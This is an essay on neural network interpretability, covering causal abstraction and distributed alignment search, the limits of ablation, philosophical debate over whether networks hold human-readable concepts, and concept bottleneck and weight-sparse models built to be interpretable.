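An output above zero means "yes", and only the input 11 produces one, with h1 = 0.60, h2 = 1.28 and y = 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08. To test whether h1 stores the first input and h2 stores the second, we take 01 as the base, where h1 is −0.34 and h2 is 0.94, and replace h1 with its value from 11, 0.60. If the hypothesis is right, both inputs should now count as on and the answer should be "yes". But y is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "no".

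The hypothesis fails only because we looked along the wrong axes. The neurons' activations are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and rotating them back recovers x1 and x2 exactly. If we rotate the activations back, swap the first coordinate and then undo the rotation, h1 becomes 0.60, h2 becomes 1.28, and the answer is "yes".

In a larger network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so distributed alignment search finds one by gradient descent. It starts with a random rotation R and many pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, it rotates both sets of activations, copies the coordinates assigned to a variable from the source to the base, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts R to bring the network's output closer to the one the simpler model predicts for that swap, while keeping the network's weights fixed.

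### Equality between pairs

The same paper applies the method to a task that psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. The network receives two pairs of objects and must output "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "false" otherwise. The right answer is "true" for A, A, B, B and for A, B, C, D, but "false" for A, B, C, C. Each object is a random vector, so the network cannot rely on having seen it before. A small three-layer ReLU network learned to do this perfectly.

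An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair is equal, then compares the two results. But the network might work differently, and Geiger and colleagues remark in the later theoretical paper that looking at its weights doesn't reveal how it works. The researchers therefore tested this algorithm against two others that also solve the task. One has a variable only for whether the first pair is equal, and the other has a variable for the identity of the first object and leaves everything else to the final step.

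In the first layer, the search found a rotation under which the obvious algorithm reached an accuracy of 1.00. Searching through groups of neurons without a rotation reached only 0.60, and the nearest match between single neurons and the learned rotation reached 0.73. Accuracy for the identity of the first object never rose much above 0.50, which is chance. These figures are the best of three runs and come from the examples used to fit the rotation, so they may be slightly too high. However, in networks with random weights, the same search raised the accuracy only when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, and the trained layers had just 16 or 32 neurons.

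Coordinates can pass every swap and still be given a misleading label. In a second experiment, BERT, an older language model, had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, as "A man is talking to someone in a car" follows from "A man is talking to someone in a taxi". The two sentences differ in one word. The researchers looked for a variable that records whether the first word entails the second, as "taxi" entails "car", and found coordinates that passed every swap. They then searched inside these coordinates with a second rotation and found that one part encoded the identity of the first word, with an accuracy of up to 0.98, and the rest encoded the second word. The model had stored the two words separately, and later layers could compute the relation between them.

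The label "entails" passed the original test in BERT because moving both words together also moves the relation between them. Only swapping half the unit could distinguish the relation from the pair of words. When the researchers tried this swap on the equality network, they could not isolate the first object (accuracy was about 0.51). The label "the first pair is equal" therefore has much better support in that network than "entails" has in BERT.

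### A language model that compares prices

In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Wu, Geiger and colleagues extended the search to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion weights that they had not trained for the task. Alpaca received an instruction with a price range, such as $1.30 to $8.55, and then an amount. It had to answer "yes" if the amount was within the range and "no" otherwise, and it was right 85% of the time. The new version of the search also learned how many coordinates each variable needs.

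The researchers compared four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly. One checks only the lower bound in an intermediate step and leaves the upper bound to the end. Another checks both bounds separately. To test for a lower-bound check, we might take as the base $3.50 with the bounds given above, and as the source $2.00 with bounds of $4 and $8. The base answer is "yes". The source amount is below its lower bound, so its result for "above the lower bound" is false. If we swap that result into the base, the answer should change to "no".

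| Intermediate variables | Best accuracy | With a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Above the lower bound? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Above the lower bound? Below the upper bound? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint of the two bounds | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The pair of bounds as one variable | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The random rotations provide a baseline for these numbers. An accuracy of 0.70 is only 0.10 above what a random rotation achieves, compared with 0.36 for the two checks, so it is further from 0.86 than it looks. The algorithms at the top of the table are not really rivals, since the first is a less detailed version of the second. An accuracy of 0.90 can exceed the model's own 85% because a swap sometimes puts the model in a better state than the one it was in.

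The learned rotation also worked in new conditions. A rotation fitted for bounds of $5.49 and $8.49 had an accuracy of 0.95 on bounds of $2.51 and $5.51. Accuracy was 0.83 when the researchers put irrelevant text before the instruction, and also when they asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". This last result is good evidence that the variables are about prices rather than the words of the answer. As a control, the researchers ran the search on a model of the same size with random weights. Accuracy there was at most 0.69, about as good as always giving the most common answer, and dropped to 0 in the tests under new conditions.

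In another test they used 1,000 examples that Alpaca got wrong, and the accuracy of the two-check algorithm was still 0.71. Alpaca therefore seems to make the same comparisons when it fails and to go wrong somewhere else, which we would not have learned from its wrong answers alone.

These results are some of the best evidence that a language model can contain variables people would recognise, but the task is very simple. Someone must propose an algorithm before the search can test it. That is easy for comparing prices, but Sun and Toneva point out that it is often unclear how to find plausible algorithms for complex tasks. A failed search does not show that a network lacks a variable, because the network may store it in a form that no rotation can isolate. Wu and colleagues add that a causal structure with a perfect score would be correct but might not be the only correct one.

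### Why causal effects can be hard to read

Many experiments use ablation, which is simpler than a swap. Researchers set a unit to zero or to its average and take the change in the output as a measure of how much the unit matters. This measure can be unreliable even though researchers have complete control over the network.

One reason is that other parts of the network can make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that switches off random units during training so that networks learn to do without them. The paper also reports that late MLP blocks tend to lower the score of the highest-scoring word.

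A later layer can hide an earlier layer's importance, as a made-up example shows. Suppose two layers raise the score of the right word by 4 and by 2, and a later layer subtracts half of what they add. The final score is 6 − 3 = 3. If we ablate the layer that adds 4, the final score is 2 − 1 = 1. That layer contributed 4, but removing it lowers the final score by only 2, so someone who looked only at the final score would underestimate its contribution by half.

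*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that compensation is a "standing coefficient", a fixed rate at which later parts respond to earlier ones, rather than a reaction to damage. In our example the rate is one half, with or without ablation. On this account, ablation to zero and ablation to the average are larger and smaller doses of the same thing. If the layer that adds 4 usually adds 3, setting it to its average lowers the final score from 3 to 2.5, instead of to 1. Both figures are correct, but neither is the single correct measure of the layer's importance.

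Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes two further problems for any method that identifies causes by considering what would have happened without them. The first is that an output may have several causes, each sufficient by itself. Suppose a model can recognise French text from either its accents or its common words. If we ablate only the accent detector or only the word detector, the model still recognises French using the other, so testing units one at a time would lead us to conclude that neither matters.

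Ablating both causes at once would reveal them, but we would have to know which two to choose. The 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct form about 105 billion pairs, and there may be three sufficient causes instead of two. This difficulty is more of a problem for finding causes than for the definition of causal abstraction. A simpler model with the rule "French if accents or common words" correctly predicts that removing either one alone doesn't change the output but removing both does. The definition also requires agreement on joint interventions, so a model that left out one of the causes would fail.

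The other problem Mueller raises is that effects in a network do not always carry over from one link to the next. Suppose neuron A raises neuron B from 1 to 3, and neuron C is active whenever B is above 0.5. Ablating B switches C off, but ablating A only lowers B to 1, which is still enough to activate C. Someone who tested each link separately would draw a path from A through B to C, although A makes no difference to whether C is active.

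## The view that there may be no human-readable meaning to find

People who look for meaning in directions, neurons or causal roles all expect to find something they can put into words. Some critics doubt that such meaning exists. Others argue that a model whose parts all have names is no easier to understand than a neural network, or that scientists can often do without the names.

### Computation below the level of words

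In the 1980s psychologists began to use small neural networks as models of the mind, an approach known as connectionism. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) set out what this approach had to claim to offer something new. We can describe in words what people do when they consciously follow rules, as beginners do with physics problems. Smolensky proposed that intuition, which covers perception, fluent speech and most other skills, uses a different kind of processing, which he called subsymbolic. In this account, the state of the intuitive system at any moment is a list of numbers, one for each unit. A concept that we have a word for is a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. A complete and exact description is usually possible only at the level of the units, so descriptions in terms of concepts are usually incomplete,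 informal or approximate.

A conventional program can give its symbols simple meanings, such as "dog", because it can perform operations of any complexity on them. A connectionist network can do only simple arithmetic at each unit, so according to this argument, the meanings of its units have to be complicated. If each unit stood for one word and the weights recorded how closely the words are associated, the network might predict how quickly people name a word, but in Smolensky's view it could never judge whether a sentence is grammatical.

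Subsymbolic units can still have meanings. Smolensky's example is a network that turned the sounds of English verbs into their past tenses, such as "go" into "went". Its units stood for features like "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", which describe the shape of the lips and the position of the tongue. A phonetician could understand that label, though few English speakers could. The network's builders had chosen these features, and Smolensky had no general answer to what hidden units would represent when a network learned its own.

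The labels researchers have since found partly fit Smolensky's view. "Curve detector" describes a feature well below the level of objects, as he would expect. The neurons for "John" and the *Titanic* fit less well, because he denied that single units have meanings like those of words, and these neurons nearly do. But his claim that no conceptual description will be complete and exact has held up so far. Even the best algorithm for Alpaca's price comparisons got some swaps wrong, and word directions accounted for only a small part of Claude's activations.

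More recently, in *Bigger than a Blackbox*, a column for the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, Hill questions why anyone expected to find human concepts in a network. Hill considers an image classifier that recognises dogs. People say they recognise a dog by its wet nose, ears and fur, and are puzzled when no node in the network corresponds to these. But they may be wrong about how they do it, and may really rely on the dog's gait or the tilt of its head. Western societies once explained personality by bodily fluids such as bile and phlegm, and we would be astonished to find a node for either. Hill concludes that the search for meaningful nodes is misguided and that a network is a "white box" whose results do not fit our familiar concepts.

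These are good reasons not to assume that networks use human concepts, but they don't prove that the concepts are absent, and researchers have found nodes for some of them. Hill's own remarks suggest one explanation. Hill finds it unsurprising that simple arithmetic on word vectors leads from "king" to "queen", because the data came from people and reflects how they organise words. Language models also learn from human writing, so we should expect many human concepts in them. The argument that there may be no human-readable meaning is stronger for a network that predicts the weather from satellite readings.

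### Working models and short explanations

McCloskey (1991) argued in *Networks and Theories* that even if a network perfectly reproduced a human ability, it would not be a theory of that ability or even a simulation of a theory, though it might help researchers develop such a theory.

Green makes a similar case in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* with an imaginary historian who trains a network with 72 hidden units to predict political revolutions. The inputs describe the economy, public morale and popular ideas, and the outputs are possible outcomes. The predictions are excellent, but the historian has not discovered that revolutions involve 72 of anything, and can say only that the units are "a distributed representation" of the situation. Green contrasts this with Mendel's genetics, in which each gene accounts for a particular trait. Similarly, a conventional model of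 grammar has a rule for attaching nouns because it would otherwise leave them unattached, whereas a network would probably do just as well without, say, unit 123.

One possible reply, from Seidenberg (1993) in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory*, is that connectionism can supply a small set of general principles that apply in many domains. The theory would then consist of those principles, and nobody would need to justify unit 123. Green thinks a claim about the general type of network is too weak to have much scientific value.

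Labelled units are a more direct reply to Green's argument. Green allows that a simulation increases our knowledge if someone can interpret its internal activity. If researchers find that unit 123 detects curves at a certain angle, and that later units use it to detect circles, that unit plays a role in the model, much as a gene does in Mendel's theory. Green's argument therefore explains what we lack until someone finds the units' meanings, but it gives no reason to think that they cannot be found.

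Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that people understand a system only if they can describe it compactly. Fewer than 100 lines of code are enough to define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and students understand those lines. But after training, the network's knowledge is in millions of weights, which may have no short description.

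Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for Go, which has 10^1600 possible games even if we count only the reasonably likely ones, with 800 moves and 100 options for each. Narrowing these down to a single game would take about 5,300 facts, each ruling out half of the games that remain. Recognising objects may be more like Go than tic-tac-toe, because the world is full of details that do not follow from one another. For example, adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. Lillicrap and Kording report that networks trained on a standard set of photographs could not readily be compressed below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that even the compressed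 versions were unreadable.

However, a description can be long without being obscure. An encyclopaedia is hard to compress for the same reason, since the facts in one entry do not follow from those in another, yet a reader can understand any single entry. Labels for a network's parts could work in the same way. Lillicrap and Kording also suggest testing whether a language for describing networks is useful by whether it lets us write a network directly, without training it. Olah and colleagues did this for the curve detectors when they set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand. The circuit is a small part of one classifier, but it shows that some parts have readable descriptions that are good enough to build from. The argument about length still counts against a short explanation of a whole network, and even someone who had read every label could not keep them all in mind at once.

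### More than one list of features

Some researchers who accept that networks contain meaningful features doubt that anyone could put them all in one list. In *The features a model thinks in*, Lucius Bushnaq imagines a language model with a 50-dimensional space that contains directions for 1,000 animals, as well as 50 directions for attributes such as size and furriness.

A version with just two attributes shows the difficulty. Let the first coordinate be size and the second furriness:

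bear = (0.8, 0.6)

elephant = (0.8, −0.6)

hamster = (−0.8, 0.6)

When a text is about a bear, the activation vector is (0.8, 0.6). We can write this as 1 × bear or as 0.8 × size + 0.6 × furriness. Each description is complete, so adding them together gives (1.6, 1.2), twice the true vector.

Suppose one circuit in the model stores facts about bears and reads the bear direction, while another deals with allergies and reads the furriness direction. If our list contains only animals, the allergy circuit will appear to have a separate connection to every animal, 1,000 in Bushnaq's full example. If the list contains only attributes, the bear circuit will appear to have a connection to each of the 50 attributes. Combining half of each description would give the right vector, but then the bear circuit would appear connected to all 50 attributes as well as to the bear, and the allergy circuit to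 all 1,000 animals as well as to furriness.

Several commenters on the post objected that a bear in this model is only a sum of attributes. They concluded that the attributes are the real features, because the model could not distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with exactly the same attributes. Bushnaq replied that a list of attributes would not show that some circuits read one particular animal's direction, and therefore suggested looking for circuits first and then seeing which directions each one reads.

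The model is imaginary, so the example proves only that a network could work like this. That possibility casts doubt on the plan to describe everything a network does in terms of a single list of features. It is not an argument against human-readable meaning, since all 1,050 features have ordinary names.

Such a list could also leave out rules that a network follows. In the exclusive-or network, exchanging x1 and x2 never changes the output, but no neuron stands for this rule, which holds because both inputs have the same weights. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit. Similarly, a chess program that chooses a move by searching through thousands of positions may have no variable that records why the move is good. A person can often put tacit knowledge into words, but only by studying how the whole system behaves, because there is no unit to label.

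### What a name guarantees

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, warned that the names programmers give to parts of their AI programs can mislead, above all the person who chose them. Such names seem to make traditional AI programs easier to understand than neural networks. In a passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), McDermott objects that a researcher who names a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is assuming what needs to be shown. He says the researcher should instead call it "G0034" and see whether anyone can be convinced that it does some part of understanding. McDermott called these names wishful mnemonics. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's gives "theorem" and "is a" as other examples, and explains that such names describe what the programmer would like the program to do rather than what it does.

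By this standard, the units in neural networks start out with appropriate names. "L28 n2760" implies no more about a unit's meaning than "G0034" would, and anyone who wants to replace it with "John" has to produce evidence.

John Wentworth goes further in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. Wentworth's example is a well-known kind of causal model with five variables: the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of these can wet the pavement, and wet pavement is slippery. The model looks easy to understand, but its mathematics does not depend on the words. The same model could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. If we replace the words with random strings, the calculations stay the same, but we no longer know what the model is about. Wentworth concludes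 that a node labelled "tree" in a logical or causal model is no more certain to track trees than a neuron is, and that a neural network at least does not give us the false impression that we know what its parts mean.

Whether this is right depends on how a node gets its value. Suppose a town connects the "rain" node to a rain gauge and the "sprinkler" node to the sprinkler's timer. The "rain" node tracks rain because of the gauge. The label only records that connection, and anyone who doubts it can inspect the gauge. If someone turns off the water supply, the "sprinkler" node will still be on whenever the timer is on, even though the sprinkler is dry. A "tree" node whose value is computed from a photograph has no such gauge. To find out whether it tracks trees, we have to test it on photographs of trees, shrubs and lamp posts, as we would test a neuron.

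Even in this case, a designer's label gives us a standard that the node can fail to meet. If the "tree" node is active for a lamp post, that is an error the designer has a reason to correct, whereas with an unlabelled neuron we would only learn more about what activates it.

A reviewer of Wentworth's post also objects that the number of parts matters. Someone could probably work out what five unlabelled quantities stand for, but 5,000 would be much harder. If a causal model needs only five to solve a problem for which a neural network needs 5,000, it is reasonable to call the causal model more interpretable. The reviewer agrees with Wentworth that a causal model with billions of unlabelled nodes would be just as hard for a person to understand as a neural network.

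### Discoveries that do not depend on labels

Even if hidden units are hard to label, scientists may not need the labels. Duede relies on an old distinction in the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, in which people come up with ideas, and the context of justification, in which they show that an idea is right. Opacity matters much less in discovery, because a good idea can come from anywhere.

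Duede's main example is about knots, which in mathematics are closed loops in three-dimensional space. Some properties of a knot stay the same however one bends it. Mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometric properties were connected with its algebraic ones, but did not know exactly how. They trained a neural network to predict an algebraic property called the signature from a list of geometric ones. The network predicted the signature correctly for about 78% of new knots, compared with 25% by chance, so there was probably a connection.

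They then calculated how strongly the network's loss depended on each input. Three inputs stood out, all of them parts of two complex numbers, λ and μ, that describe the knot's geometry. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the slope, which is the real part of λ/μ, and guessed how it was related to the signature. They found knots that broke their first guess, corrected it, and proved that there is a constant c such that every knot K of the relevant kind (hyperbolic knots) satisfies

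|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c·vol(K) / inj(K)³

where σ is the signature, and vol and inj are two further geometric quantities. The proof does not mention the network, so nobody needs to know what its hidden units stand for in order to accept the theorem.

One could object that finding the three important inputs was itself a way of interpreting the network. Duede answers that the inputs had known meanings from the start, and that the mathematicians could have found the same three by trying different combinations. This answer is fair, but it also means that the method relied heavily on inputs whose meanings were already known. If the network had worked from pictures of knots, the same calculation would have picked out pixels, which would have helped the mathematicians much less in forming a conjecture.

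In a second case, which did not involve this step, researchers trained a network to forecast where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. They measured success by the probability that a randomly chosen place with an aftershock gets a higher score than a randomly chosen place without one, which is 0.5 for pure guessing. This probability was 0.583 for the best existing theory and 0.85 for the network. The researchers then compared the network's forecasts with maps of known physical quantities. Three quantities that geophysicists had not thought relevant, including the maximum change in shear stress, accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. A theory that uses these quantities can be tested against real earthquakes, whether or not any hidden unit represents them.

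### When the output itself needs justification

People often want to rely on the network's output itself. Duede accepts that opacity is a problem when a doctor acts on a network's diagnosis, or when biologists want to treat a predicted protein structure as established. A good record on test data gives some reason for confidence, but Duede thinks it usually falls short of what a scientific discipline demands.

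Defenders of computational reliabilism disagree. Durán and Jongsma, quoted by Doboszewski and Elder, hold that researchers are justified in believing an AI system's results if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. On this view, nobody has to understand how the system works, just as people can trust a microscope without understanding its optics.

It is hard to know that a system will stay reliable. Zednik retells a story, probably untrue, about a network trained to distinguish friendly tanks from enemy ones. All the photographs of friendly tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of enemy tanks on a cloudy one, so the network learned to recognise the weather. It would have had an excellent record on more photographs from the same collection. A heatmap, which highlights the pixels that contributed most to the output, would probably have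 revealed the problem by highlighting the clouds. A reliabilist can rightly answer that the test was too narrow and that photographs taken in other weather would also have exposed the fault, but someone would first have to suspect that the weather mattered.

Doboszewski and Elder recommend trusting opaque methods only where other methods provide independent checks. Astronomers used several methods to reconstruct the first image of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Overall, the results favoured a ring, but the bright spots on it moved from one method to another, so astronomers trust the ring but not the spots. A neural network could serve as another method even if nobody could label its units. However, a network trained on simulations of the gas around the black hole would inherit their errors, and labelling its units would not correct them. None of the simulations that astronomers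 tested matched all eleven observed properties.

Mathematics has an especially good kind of independent check. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) starts from the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map without giving neighbouring countries the same one. In 1977 Appel and Haken proved it with a program that checked 1,834 cases. The calculation was too long to check by hand, but they knew what the program was doing at every step. Even a neural network that had never misjudged a case would provide only strong evidence rather than a proof, because nobody would know what procedure it was following.

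If an opaque system writes a full proof in a formal language such as Lean, a simple program that people understand can check that every step follows from earlier ones. Duede and Davey argue that this gives us mathematical knowledge, even if the proof is too long for a person to read and nobody knows how the system found it. Doctors have no comparable program for checking a diagnosis.

When a network makes decisions about people, those involved need different explanations depending on their role. Zednik distinguishes six roles around the bank's risk model for loans, taking the roles from work by Tomsett and colleagues and the kinds of question from the vision scientist David Marr.

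| Person | Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Employee who enters the data | What | What output does the program give for this application? |
| Employee who decides on the loan | Why | Does 0.794 indicate a high financial risk? |
| Applicant | Why | Did my low income lead to the refusal? |
| Earlier customer whose data trained the program | Why | What information about me does it draw on? |
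| Regulator | Why | Does it treat people born abroad as a higher risk? |
| Engineer | How | Which internal variables lead from the application to the output? |

Marr's framework also includes questions about where in the hardware a computation happens. For Zednik, why-questions are about the world in which the program learned and now operates, so answering them means "looking out" rather than inside. On this account, engineers have the most use for labels on hidden units.

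This works less well for the applicant and the regulator than Zednik suggests. A program that is right 95% of the time may be reliable enough for the bank, but a rejected applicant cannot tell from that figure whether their case is among the other 5%. Doboszewski and Elder make a related point about courts that use software to predict whether defendants will reoffend. A mistaken image of a black hole is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a defendant may be entitled to an assurance that race played no part in the decision.

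Suppose the loan program receives an applicant's home address but not their place of birth. A heatmap might show that the address counted against the applicant, but not whether the program used it to estimate the value of their house or to predict whether they were born abroad. Comparing applicants from different neighbourhoods may not help if more immigrants live in the cheaper ones. The regulator would then need to know what the program infers from the address, which is a question about its hidden units.

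## The view that meaning has to be built in

All the methods so far start from a trained network and look for the meaning of its parts. Other researchers prefer to decide before training what some of the parts should stand for, and then train the network so that they do. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made an influential early case for this in 2019, urging people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. *Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) takes up one of her arguments, about surrogates, which are simpler models trained to imitate a black box and then studied in its place. A surrogate can make the same predictions as the original for different reasons, so it may give a false account of how the original reached its decisions.

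This argument is weak against ablations and swaps, which are experiments on the network itself. But these experiments can still fail if the network never learned the variable a person wants to ask about. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained an ordinary network to grade arthritis from knee X-rays, then used linear probes to look for ten concepts that radiologists use. The probes' average error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for networks trained to represent those concepts.

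### From an X-ray to concepts to a grade

In a concept bottleneck model, people choose the concepts and label every training example with them. For the knees, the model has to predict a severity grade from 0 to 3, and the concepts include bone spurs and a narrowing of the space in the joint. The model has two parts:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here g is a large network that turns the X-ray x into ten numbers, one per concept, and f is a small network that computes the grade from those ten numbers alone. Training minimises

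error in the grade + λ × total error in the concepts

The second term penalises the "bone spur" unit whenever its value differs from the radiologist's score for bone spurs, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. One can also train the two parts separately, g on the concept labels alone and f on the true concept values.

A user can correct a concept and rerun f. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that there are only two concepts, both between 0 and 1, and that f is

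grade = 0.3 + 1.5 × narrowing + 1.2 × bone spur

If g gives 0.2 for narrowing and 0.9 for a bone spur, the result is 0.3 + 0.3 + 1.08 = 1.68, which rounds to grade 2. A radiologist notices that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes 0.9 to 0. The result drops to 0.6, which rounds to grade 1, so the radiologist also learns that the model would not have given grade 2 without the spur.

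On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The jointly trained model had an average error of 0.418 grades, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. When Koh and colleagues replaced just two of the ten predicted concepts with the true values, the error fell to about 0.3. They also tested the models on CUB, a standard collection of bird photographs with 200 species and 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The joint model named the right species 80.1% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the ordinary network.

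Replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones does not always help. In a joint model of the X-rays with a very small λ, it slightly increased the error. The units were named after the concepts, but f had learned to use their values in some other way.

### What else a concept's value can carry

A bottleneck limits how many numbers reach f, but each number can carry more than its name suggests. Researchers call this concept leakage. Suppose a model has to distinguish crows, ravens and swans, and its only concept is "black wings":

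| Species | True value | Unit's value | Rounded value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Raven | 1 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Swan | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |

The unit always classifies the wings correctly, but f can also tell crows from ravens by checking whether the unit's value is above 0.95. Joint training encourages this because outputting 0.91 instead of 0.99 for one of the two species adds very little to the concept error and greatly reduces the species error.

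Leakage can cause a true correction to produce a wrong answer. If a raven's wings shine in the sun and the unit outputs 0.3, a user may rightly change this to 1. But f has learned to associate values near 1 with crows, so the model now classifies the raven as a crow.

One way to measure leakage is to ask how much the exact value reveals about the answer once we know the yes-or-no value. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as

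leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer y in bits, c is the yes-or-no concept and ĉ is the unit's exact value. If the three species are equally common, knowing that the wings are black leaves one bit of uncertainty (crow or raven) in two thirds of cases, or 0.67 bits on average. The exact value leaves none, so the leakage is 0.67 bits. *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses a related score that divides by the total uncertainty about the answer, here 1.58 bits, which gives 0.42.

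Another test is to retrain the model after shuffling the concept labels among the images. The labels no longer describe the images, so a model that relies on what its concepts mean should do no better than chance. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) includes this test in a comparison that showed strong leakage in label-free bottleneck models, whose concepts and labels come from other AI models instead of people. The final step of these models used information about the answer contained in the exact concept values.

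Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 would stop the leak in our example, but the model could then only guess between crow and raven, and its accuracy would fall from 100% to 67%. On real data, the loss of accuracy varies. When Koh and colleagues trained f on the true yes-or-no values for the birds, accuracy was 76.0%, about four points below the joint model. When they instead kept joint training but squeezed each concept's value into the range from 0 to 1 before passing it to f, accuracy was 77.6% and corrections worked better.

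Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that rounding can also fail to remove the extra information. Most work on the bird photographs gives every image of a species the same concept labels, even if the bird's tail is out of the picture. Each species therefore has its own pattern of 112 yes-or-no answers, and a model can recognise the species first and then fill in the pattern. With these labels, a simple classifier using the concept values lost less than one point of accuracy when the values were rounded. With labels for what is visible in each photograph, it lost 5 points for a standard bottleneck model and 13 for a concept embedding model, which gives f a vector for each concept as well as a score.

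The audit also tested classifiers that received only the human-assigned concept labels for each photograph. They named the right species at most 37.5% of the time, whereas published models exceed 70%. A model could exceed 37.5% using only the named concepts, because a single worker labelled each photograph and made mistakes, and yes-or-no labels leave out the degrees of a property that an image can show. But a gap this large suggests that much of the published models' accuracy comes from something other than the named concepts.

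Saralajew and colleagues built models whose concept scores each depended on one small patch of a bird photograph. A classifier using the scores was right 72% of the time when each score could depend on the whole image, and 43% when each came from a patch of 33 by 33 pixels. Even these local scores often came from the wrong part of the bird. When all photographs of a species shared the same concept labels, the patch behind a head concept was near the head in 80% of cases, but the patch behind a body concept was near the body in only 18%. The model was mostly using the head, which identifies the species well, to predict the other concepts. With separate labels for each photograph, the figures were 59% and 46%.

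Someone who reads "brown wing" in such a model's output learns that birds of this species usually have brown wings, and may think the model has looked at the wing. The unit had its name before training, but people still needed the same kind of experiment they use on unlabelled neurons to find out what it responds to.

### Arrows between the concepts

In a standard bottleneck model, every concept feeds directly into the answer and none affects another. Correcting the model's value for "smoker" therefore doesn't change its value for "bronchitis". Dominici and colleagues' causal concept graph models let the concepts predict one another. Training starts with a weight for every possible arrow between two variables. It removes arrows with small weights and penalises loops, such as inferring a smile from high cheeks and high cheeks from a smile. A person can follow the resulting graph from the answer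 back to its causes in the model.

These models came within two percentage points of an ordinary network on all four datasets. On photographs of celebrities, correcting seven variables raised accuracy on the remaining ones by about 15 points, because each correction also changed the variables that depended on it. Standard bottleneck models needed corrections to all their concepts for a similar gain.

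As in the coloured digits example, a model's arrows may not match causes in the world. Causally reliable bottleneck models try to make them match. A statistical procedure proposes the arrows, and a language model with access to background documents checks the doubtful ones.

De Felice and colleagues tested this on artificial datasets for which they knew the true graph. In one about proteins in cells, with 17 true arrows, the statistical procedure made 17 mistakes and the language model reduced them to 7. In one about weather, with 66 true arrows, there were 22 mistakes both before and after the language model was used. The method gets much closer to the true causes than a standard bottleneck model, which made 117 mistakes on the weather data. But a user still could not safely assume that any single arrow shows a real cause.

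A graph also lets researchers block an influence. In a made-up hiring task, "attractive" affected "should be hired" only through "qualified". When the researchers fixed "qualified" at one value, changing "attractive" no longer affected the decision. In a standard bottleneck model, the same step raised the effect from 12% to 22%, because "attractive" had its own direct connection to the decision.

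The zero offers limited reassurance because, in both kinds of graph model, each variable also depends on unnamed quantities that a network computes from the input. These quantities help when the list of concepts is too short. On a dataset about lung disease, removing some concepts lowered a standard bottleneck model's score from 71% to 56%, while the causally reliable model stayed at about 71%. The missing information must have reached the answer without passing through a named variable. An applicant's looks in a photograph could affect a model's answer by the same route, even after someone has blocked every arrow from the variable called "attractive".

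### Training for small circuits

Concept labels are hard to supply for a language model because it deals with almost any subject. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI built in sparsity instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which made it harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

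The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they used a program to search the sparse model for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when everything else in the model was held at its average activation. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from the sparse model while leaving the rest intact severely harmed the model's performance, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

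One task is to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections. A node is a neuron, a channel of an attention head, or a point where a part reads from or writes to the stream. One early neuron is positive for any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value from there. That value determines which mark the model writes.

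A circuit for lists shows how such an explanation can predict a model's mistakes. To decide whether to close one bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one open bracket in 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. A label that only summarised past examples, such as "tracks nesting depth", would not have led anyone to expect this error.

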